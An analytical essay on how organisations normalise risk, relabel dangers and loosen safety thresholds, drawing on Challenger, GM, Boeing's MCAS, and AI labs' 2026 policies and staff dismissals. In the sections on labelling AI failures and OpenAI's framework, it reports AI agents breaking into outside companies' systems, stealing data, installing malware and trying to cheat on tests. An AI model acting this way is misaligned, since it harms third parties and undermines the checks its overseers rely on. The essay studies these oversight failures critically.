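The argument about the O-rings was nine years old by then. NASA and Thiokol had not expected hot gas to touch the seals, but a 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos on the subject, which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to them.

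In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with a partly eroded O-ring. It was the worst such damage that inspectors ever found on a main seal in that type of joint, but NASA's top-level review before the next flight did not cover it. As more damaged seals came back, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they would accept. After inspectors found an eroded backup seal in 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

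The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book on the launch decision is discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the normalization of deviance. People break a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice. Moore and colleagues described a similar slide among auditors, but besides having their own earlier approvals to defend, NASA's managers could point to a series of safe landings and sincerely regard them as evidence.

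The 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still have succeeded about 29% of the time (0.95^24). None of them had launched in weather as cold as that forecast for January 28. A developer that has released several models despite the same unresolved test result has similarly weak evidence. The absence of harm so far rules out only a very high risk, and it is even weaker evidence about a new model that is more capable than the earlier ones.

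### Deadlines

Challenger is a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Many other launches presumably went well after equally tense meetings. Finding out whether deadlines generally make reviewers worse requires comparing many decisions made close to a deadline with many that were not.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether medicines approved close to a deadline were less safe. A 1992 US law had set the Food and Drug Administration target dates for deciding on new drugs, and approvals began to cluster just before those dates. The researchers found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than drugs approved at other times. The agency said its own data did not support the finding. The researchers corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion.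 Even if the pattern is real, the study is observational, so drugs approved just before a deadline may have differed from the others in ways that made them riskier.

No comparable study of AI releases exists, only reports about individual models. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3, whereas testers of the older GPT-4 had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

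That reply could be true, since software can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. But automation doesn't shorten the time it takes to understand a surprising result. It would be more informative to know whether a bad result on the last day could still have delayed the launch. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders said in May 2024 that it was fine if reaching their safety standard delayed releases. They were responding to the departure of two senior safety researchers, not to complaints about testing time.

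These reports are old and concern models far weaker than today's. In 2026 the public dispute has been more about what happens to staff who press safety concerns than about how many days are allowed for testing.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI then allowed two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their main technical contact. All three researchers had argued publicly or internally for more caution. Balesni, for example, wanted developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read.

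The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an article by three Wall Street Journal reporters that appeared in the Hindustan Times. On September 1 the news site The Information published details of how OpenAI's latest model worked, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

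Two of the three say OpenAI linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. In NPR's report, published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told the third, Wang, that it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company to remove it.

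OpenAI rejects this account. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, in Financial Express, includes a statement from the company's research leaders, who said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

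Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute, because the company has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to, because "the way you communicated with METR" could refer to using an unapproved app or to unwelcome candour. A dismissal for using the app would be much easier to defend. OpenAI also has a real interest in protecting its designs from competitors.

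But the effect on the remaining staff depends little on who is right. If they see the company fire the employee who was its main contact with an outside reviewer, without a public explanation, they can't tell which conversations are safe, so it is safer to have fewer of them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account under their own names.

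There had been earlier disputes of this kind. In 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Early in 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company gave a separate reason in each case and neither case proves retaliation, but they show how hard it is for an outsider or a worried colleague to rule it out.

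### What whistleblower law covers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. This leaves a gap for AI staff, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a 2024 open letter and said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers safety warnings only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar by protecting staff who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The tester with the doubtful result could hardly claim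 to know that 50 people would be hurt, but after another week's work she might well meet the bill's standard.

Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Even if the law passes, it would mainly help employees who had already lost their jobs, and they would have to argue that the company's stated reason for firing them was false. It is also unclear whether ordinary conversations with an evaluator like METR would count as reports of danger. Much of what an outside reviewer learns from staff is more mundane, such as which test broke last week or which chart leaves something out.

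### Safeguards inside the company

Nobody has tested the safeguards below in an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The case for them rests mainly on what went wrong where they were missing.

A developer can decide how long a review will last before it sets the launch date. The drug study suggests that a deadline for reviewers may itself produce hasty approvals. A minimum review period would be safer, with the launch date depending on when the review ends. Managers could still shorten the period under pressure, but they would have to do so openly.

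Putting the burden of proof on those who want to release is harder than it sounds. NASA already had this rule, and its contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Yet in one evening the burden shifted to those who objected, without anyone announcing a change. A written rule probably needs someone in the meeting whose job is to notice such a shift. That person might ask the managers to write down their evidence that the launch is safe, then ask the engineers who produced the data whether they would sign it. At Thiokol, a manager signed the final recommendation, and Boisjoly did not see the final version until the next day.

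A reporting line to the board would let reviewers bypass managers who are responsible for meeting the launch date. This matters more if reviewers work inside the product teams. OpenAI moved in that direction in 2026, when it broke up a central team and placed its biological and cyber specialists with the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article also gives the case for the change. People can file warnings with a central team that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit near the engineers may catch problems earlier. Both arguments seem right, but specialists can work beside the engineers and still report to someone who isn't responsible for a launch. A direct line does not oblige the board to act on a warning, but it prevents the board from claiming that it wasn't told.

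Recorded dissent would address another failure at Challenger. At the end of the teleconference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch, and nobody answered. Boisjoly had already lost the argument in front of his own bosses. If each engineer had written down a view before the managers gave theirs, and the notes had gone to the officials in charge, those officials would have seen that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall centre, testified that he would have objected had he known this. His testimony is modest support, because this was easy to say after the disaster. Written dissent can become a ritual in which the same few people object every time and everyone else learns to ignore them.

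Protected contact with outside reviewers means that staff know in advance what they may share, and that the company will not punish them for sharing it. Korbak has called for clear rules of this kind. Anthropic came close to one in October 2026, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with METR except in certain categories. A short list of exceptions is much easier to follow than a general duty to be careful, and it makes a vague accusation harder to sustain later. But one of the exceptions is the models' architecture, or internal design. The dismissed OpenAI researchers feared that new architectures would make models harder to understand and control, so under a rule like Anthropic's they would not have been free to discuss their main concern with METR.

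## When a known danger is filed under a harmless label

Staff who report a danger also have to classify it. The category usually determines which team reviews it, how soon, and what that team must establish before closing the case. If staff file a dangerous fault as a minor annoyance, it will get no serious review even if everyone then follows the procedure.

A label can also decide whether a legal duty applies. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a defect to be safety-related must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, but has no such deadline if it regards the same defect as a nuisance. Whoever picks the label therefore has a reason to prefer the milder one, and can often use it without saying anything false. For example, it is true that an engine cutting out on the road is inconvenient, but that description leaves out the danger.

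### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold over two million small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and meant the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported at least 13 deaths, and that for 11 years nobody at the company had seen a safety problem. By 2017 the toll was 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017).

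GM's board asked a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out what had happened. His team interviewed over 230 people. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) concluded that staff had treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue.

GM had plenty of warning that the Chevrolet Cobalt could stall. In 2004 one stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. The Cobalt programme's quality manager also had a stall while driving, but he and others still thought of it as a convenience issue, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. GM staff said they classed the first Cobalt complaint as unrelated to safety because they thought a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road, according to the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. GM had made a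 similar case to the regulator in May 2004, in a demonstration at its proving ground.

The complaint then went to committees that considered changes to cars already in production. One of them included engineers for many of the vehicle's systems, so that somebody would notice if a fault in one affected another. Nobody on that committee connected the complaint to the airbags. In March 2005 GM closed the complaint without a fix because no proposed solution made an acceptable business case.

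Valukas thought the label had contributed to this result because staff who saw the problem as an inconvenience gave it less attention and weighed the cost of fixing it. Cost would not have mattered if they had recognised a safety defect. The label saved GM the cost of a better switch and, for nine years, the cost of a recall. Engineers chose the label themselves, and the company's safety investigators and lawyers later accepted it.

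The mistake also reinforced itself. Staff chose the mild label partly because they didn't realise that the airbags would be off, and because of that label, few of the people who might have noticed were asked to look. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

Accounts differ on whether anyone at GM chose the label in bad faith. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* quotes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, as saying that Valukas found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no employee who had traded safety against cost. But Valukas had a conflict of interest, because he chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that GM knew very well that stalling was a safety defect. Stalling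 had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and GM had fought a court case on the question and lost.

That shows what the company as a whole had reason to know, but not what a particular engineer believed when filling in a form. GM's handling of the word "stall" is more telling, because it shows that at least one person understood that the wording affected what the company would have to do. A February 2005 notice to dealers used the word, but GM later removed such references, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The employee who drafted the later bulletin told investigators that GM avoided the word because it suggested the cars needed a recall.

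### A list of words to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) settled the regulator's case against GM, which paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty, and admitted that it had reported the defect too late. An attachment reproduces slides from a GM training session in January 2008. One slide lists "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. The list includes lurid terms such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", but also "safety", "dangerous", "defect", "serious" and "problem".

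The next slide suggests replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and saying that a defective part "does not perform to design". Another slide gives examples of comments that don't help to solve problems, including a driver's remark that a fault was dangerous and had almost caused an accident.

Some of the advice in the slides is sensible. An engineer learns more from "visible crack 25mm long" than from "failed", and staff are also told to follow up any risk they identify. But a manager can't tell from a measurement how urgent a fault is. If the driver is no longer allowed to write that the fault nearly caused an accident, the report omits the most important fact.

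One clear motive for the training was to avoid public embarrassment. In the slides, GM asks staff to imagine their words in a newspaper and shows memos that had embarrassed other carmakers. The slides don't explain why GM misjudged the ignition switch, because staff had chosen that label years earlier and the session was for engineers who designed interior trim. But they do show that GM taught some staff to avoid the words most likely to get a fault reviewed as a safety defect. The settlement required GM to disavow such statements in its training.

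### Boeing and MCAS

The reasons for Boeing's label are easier to trace, because the people who chose it wrote them down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail. An older function, the Speed Trim System, also moved the stabiliser, but more slowly.

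In May 2013 a Boeing team discussed what to call its new software, MCAS. Someone complained in the company's tracking database that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changed manuals and training. According to a June 7 email summarising the outcome, stressing that MCAS was a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact", so staff would describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim and keep calling it MCAS among themselves.

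The team checked this plan with an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The representative agreed.

The label protected one of the aircraft's main selling points. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of extra training, through lectures or computer lessons, with no time in a simulator. That same May, the chief project engineer had listed the effects of adding MCAS among the possible risks to this goal.

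The FAA heard about MCAS in pieces. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings had presented it as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions, so the FAA didn't examine it closely. An international team of aviation authorities found that the information had gone to groups that had little contact with one another. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a special paper on it. Writing that paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

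On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful and let it activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

That June, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS, which had troubled a test pilot, was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think it was a safety issue, except, as he correctly noted, that a pilot could fight the system and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

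On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The 2013 records show that the team chose its description at least partly to limit scrutiny and training, but not that anyone knew MCAS could bring down an aircraft. The team was describing a weaker system than the one that flew, and the committee concedes that the description was technically accurate. Boeing says its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. Boeing removed MCAS from the manuals and withheld test data, but the committee found it difficult to know whether the company did so to deceive or out of poor judgement.

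The data Boeing withheld from the FAA included a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". The risk was masked as well as reframed, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the label alone.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, concentrating on the events of 2016. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the conditions in which MCAS could operate. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. But a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, so intent was hard to prove against an individual even with the emails as evidence.

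### Experiments on labels

Both cases ended in disaster, so we can't tell from them how often a mild label does no harm. Researchers have tested in a few laboratory experiments whether describing a choice differently changes what people do.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked people to play managers deciding whether to keep to a costly industry agreement on pollution. Some faced a small fine for breaking it, with little chance of detection, while others faced no penalty. Those facing the fine kept to the agreement less often and were more likely to describe the choice as a business decision, whereas those facing no penalty tended to see it as an ethical one. The fine seems to have led people to consider whether breaking the agreement would pay instead of whether it was right. GM's committees made a similar shift when they asked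 whether a better switch made business sense.

The factories were imaginary, and the participants described the decision in their own terms, so they might have decided first and picked a description to match. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) ruled out that possibility by assigning the label. People played a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. The rules and payoffs were always the same, but about two-thirds cooperated when it was called the Community Game, and about a third when it was called the Wall Street Game.

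The name had a large effect, but perhaps only because players inferred from it how their partners would behave. Neither experiment tested specialists, who have more time and more facts when they judge technical evidence. Still, the experiments make it plausible that a label affects how people think about a case as well as who reviews it. Even if a label didn't change how a company's staff think, it could send a case to the wrong reviewers.

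### Labels for AI failures

AI developers can label misbehaviour by a model in many ways, because people rarely know the cause at first. The table shows what might happen to the same episode under four labels. The details are illustrative, since companies organise this work differently. "Misalignment" means that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Label | Who probably handles it | What they ask | When they close it |
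|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Product engineers | Which part of the software caused it? | When the fix works |
| Misconfigured test | Testing staff | What did we set up wrongly? | When the test runs properly |
| Security matter | Security staff | How did the agent get in, and what did it reach? | When they have cut off its access |
| Misalignment | Safety researchers | Why did the model do this, and would it do it elsewhere? | When they can explain it and have looked for it in other settings |

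An incident at Anthropic shows how several labels can each fit the same event well. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access, which the company's models used to get into the systems of three outside companies. The models took data from one company and installed malware at another. Anthropic found out only months later, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI led it to review its records.

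"Misconfigured test" and "security matter" are both accurate labels, since the contractor's error let the models reach real companies and three companies had intruders. But disconnecting the environment would not explain the models' conduct outside it. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the models were being tested on cybersecurity. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to break into things, so if it had every reason to think the targets were part of the exercise, it may have done only what the testers asked. If it had signs that the targets were real and carried on, the incident is evidence of misalignment. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out, and staff whose job is to repair the test have little reason to do that.

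The word "test" may also have helped to hide the break-ins. In a hacking test, a successful intrusion looks like an ordinary result.

Everyone who describes such an incident has something at stake. A developer would usually rather blame a contractor's mistake than a flaw in its model, and a contractor would prefer the reverse. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies, and he and Hadfield present the incident as a failure of oversight. Accounts can differ even on what the agents were trying to do. Freedman and Hadfield write that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, whereas METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

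A developer can also apply a mild label to a whole model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, notes that Boeing also defended MCAS by pointing to its success on a military tanker, where it worked differently. A developer would make much the same argument by calling a new model a minor update and relying on the tests its predecessor had passed.

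### How to check a label

A reviewer can start by restating the finding as its worst credible consequence. A consequence is credible if the reviewer can describe each step leading to it and the evidence doesn't rule out any of those steps. For GM, the restatement would have been that the engine cuts out at speed and the car crashes. Someone would then also have asked what else stops working when the switch leaves "run". For the Anthropic incident, the restatement might be that a model attacks a real organisation during routine work and nobody notices for months.

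This helps because most labels for AI failures name a cause, and people argue about causes for a long time. GM's settlement addressed the same problem by barring the company from delaying a recall meeting on the grounds that it hadn't yet found the exact cause or a remedy.

The reviewer can then ask which review each plausible label would trigger. If "misconfigured test" leads to a repair and "misalignment" leads to a delayed release, choosing the label also decides whether the release is delayed, so the developer should choose it as carefully as it would make any release decision. Until someone has ruled out the more serious label, the case should get the more demanding review. Several teams can work on the same case at once, since a break-in can be both a security problem and a sign of misalignment.

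The third step is to have somebody outside the product team assign the label, though a different job title isn't enough to make someone an independent check. Boeing's authorized representative was supposed to act for the FAA but approved the plan anyway, and GM's lawyers and safety investigators accepted a label that engineers had already chosen. It would probably work better if the outsider read the raw record and picked a label before seeing the team's. Any disagreement would then be visible, and anyone who wanted a less serious label would have to give a reason in writing.

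An outside reviewer should also look beyond the cases marked as safety problems. A request for GM's safety file in 2005 would probably have missed the Cobalt complaint. The settlement addressed this problem by requiring GM to meet with the regulator every month to discuss its new bulletins to dealers and its most frequent warranty claims, whether or not GM thought they concerned safety. A reviewer of an AI developer could ask for a random sample of closed bug reports, along with every incident in which an agent reached a system it wasn't meant to reach. The reviewer could also compare the names that staff use in internal messages with those in the documents they send out, which at Boeing would have turned up the email of June 7.

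Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and it would produce false alarms. Staff who have to imagine the worst about every glitch will soon do it mechanically. A developer could limit the full procedure to findings that involve real systems, deception or dangerous knowledge, and check only a sample of the rest. The developer should also repeat the check when the system changes, because a fair label can become badly wrong, as happened with MCAS over three years.

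## When the threshold moves

After staff have labelled a danger and tested for it, they compare the result with a threshold that the developer set and can change. Changing the threshold is another way to reframe a risk, because a model that would have failed in March can pass in June even if neither the model nor its safeguards have improved.

The change is usually harder to spot than a higher number. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has secured the model against theft by criminals and by its own employees. It could later redefine the capability so that only "substantial" help counts. It could stop requiring protection against theft by employees, or accept measures that detect theft where it used to require ones that prevent it. Or it could replace the fixed conditions with its own judgement, promising to release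 the model only if it believes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Any of these edits might be right. A library also helps a novice a little, so a framework probably needs a word like "substantial". But a reviewer who checks the model only against the current text won't find out whether it would have failed the previous version.

### Small steps

Small changes can mislead even a careful reviewer, because they compound. Suppose a framework tolerates 100 successful attacks on a model's safeguards in every million attempts, and the developer raises this limit by 10% at each of five revisions. The limit ends at

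100 × 1.1^5 ≈ 161,

which is 61% wider than at the start. A reviewer who compares each version with the one before sees five changes of 10%. If that reviewer objects only to changes above 20%, they never object.

Psychologists have also asked whether people become less alert when standards slip slowly. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported an experiment in which 76 people, most of them students, played a kind of auditor. Each saw photographs of a jar of pennies along with an estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. But the computer had a one-in-ten chance of checking the estimate, and it fined them $5 if they had approved one that was off by more than 10%.

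Participants saw estimates of the money in a jar that always held about $10. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the other group approved 24%. In a second experiment, participants made their own estimates after two rounds at $14. The gradual group estimated $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23, which suggests that the slow rise changed what people believed as well as what they approved.

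These results are not reliable, although they fit the problem of moving thresholds very well. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. He has since written that he took part in a direct replication, which did not confirm the original results. His account appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from. According to his entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had the raw data.

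Other research is mixed. People seem more likely to act dishonestly themselves when the temptation grows gradually than when it comes all at once, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*. But reviewers judge other people's conduct, and in *Why financial executives do bad things*, auditors who evaluated executives' decisions about misreporting earnings did not react to whether the conduct had worsened gradually.

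So nobody has firmly established that reviewers stop noticing gradual change. The reviewer in the arithmetic example is comparing the limit with the wrong version, which is much easier to fix than an inability to notice the change.

### A promise to write the test in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest framework to study because the company publishes every version with a changelog. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

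The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2, for the models of the day, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk. It also contained a promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes. The promise was valuable because staff who write a test before any model comes close to failing it don't yet know which wording would be convenient.

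Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025. The company explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards.

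Seven weeks later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. It also announced that it had "ruled out" a need for ASL-4.

When Obsolete asked about the old promise, a spokesperson for Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was only a partial answer, because the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to the threshold, and the new policy did not set these out in detail. Anthropic had described the danger in advance, but not the test results that would prove a model had become that dangerous. The finding that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 therefore depended more on judgement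 at the time of release than the 2023 policy was meant to allow.

The change was public but easy to miss. The March 31 entry on Anthropic's updates page mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced. Readers can learn that Anthropic dropped the earlier commitment only from the changelog at the end of the policy.

### Other changes before a release

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

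Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause that, and few employees could steal the model anyway. The threats from automated AI research mostly didn't involve theft.

The argument is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a model that was not close to release. But Anthropic was about to use the standard for the first time, and it didn't say in the changelog whether its security would have met the older wording. If it would have, the change made no difference to Opus 4 and could have waited; otherwise, Anthropic needed the change to release the model on schedule.

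In an earlier revision, Anthropic relaxed rules it had just broken. In October 2024, it reviewed its compliance with its first policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy, published with the review, extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later.

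Anthropic argued that the short interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the study of drug approvals near deadlines somewhat supports the concern about rushed work. Still, a three-day delay is a weak reason for a three-month extension. Outsiders can make this criticism only because Anthropic voluntarily published its lapses alongside the new rules.

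### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, calls the new version the framework's most significant update yet.

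The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can make the argument too. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

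The change gives reviewers less to check. They could previously ask whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they have to ask whether Anthropic believes it is ahead and how good its argument is. In most cases, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on both the risk assessment and the release.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

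This could well be true, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most presumably do. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, defending the new version in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. But if the old text already allowed for careless rivals, Anthropic didn't need to drop the pledge to deal with them. Dropping it mainly gave Anthropic a more honest description of what it would do.

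The gain in honesty matters, because a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false comfort. But staff and the public can no longer hold the company to a clear rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

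The timing fits either reading. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that discovers it can't measure a threshold ought to rewrite it, but that is also when it has the most to gain from a looser one.

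### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs safety, on April 15, 2025, one day before it released the models o3 and o4-mini. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability to act without human help. The system card for the two models, which reports their safety tests, lists three: "Biological and Chemical Capability, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement". An internal advisory group found that neither model reached the High threshold in any of them.

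OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies, and that the framework should focus on severe, measurable risks. It had also narrowed the autonomy category to self-improvement and moved wider abilities, such as a model copying itself and surviving on its own, to a list of subjects for further research.

The narrower definition of autonomy could have mattered for o3. According to the same system card, METR found that the two models were better at working autonomously than any other public model, and that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at test tasks. METR did not think this was a significant catastrophic risk, so the advisory group might well have reached the same verdict under the 2023 text, but its verdict covered only the new categories.

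The revised framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

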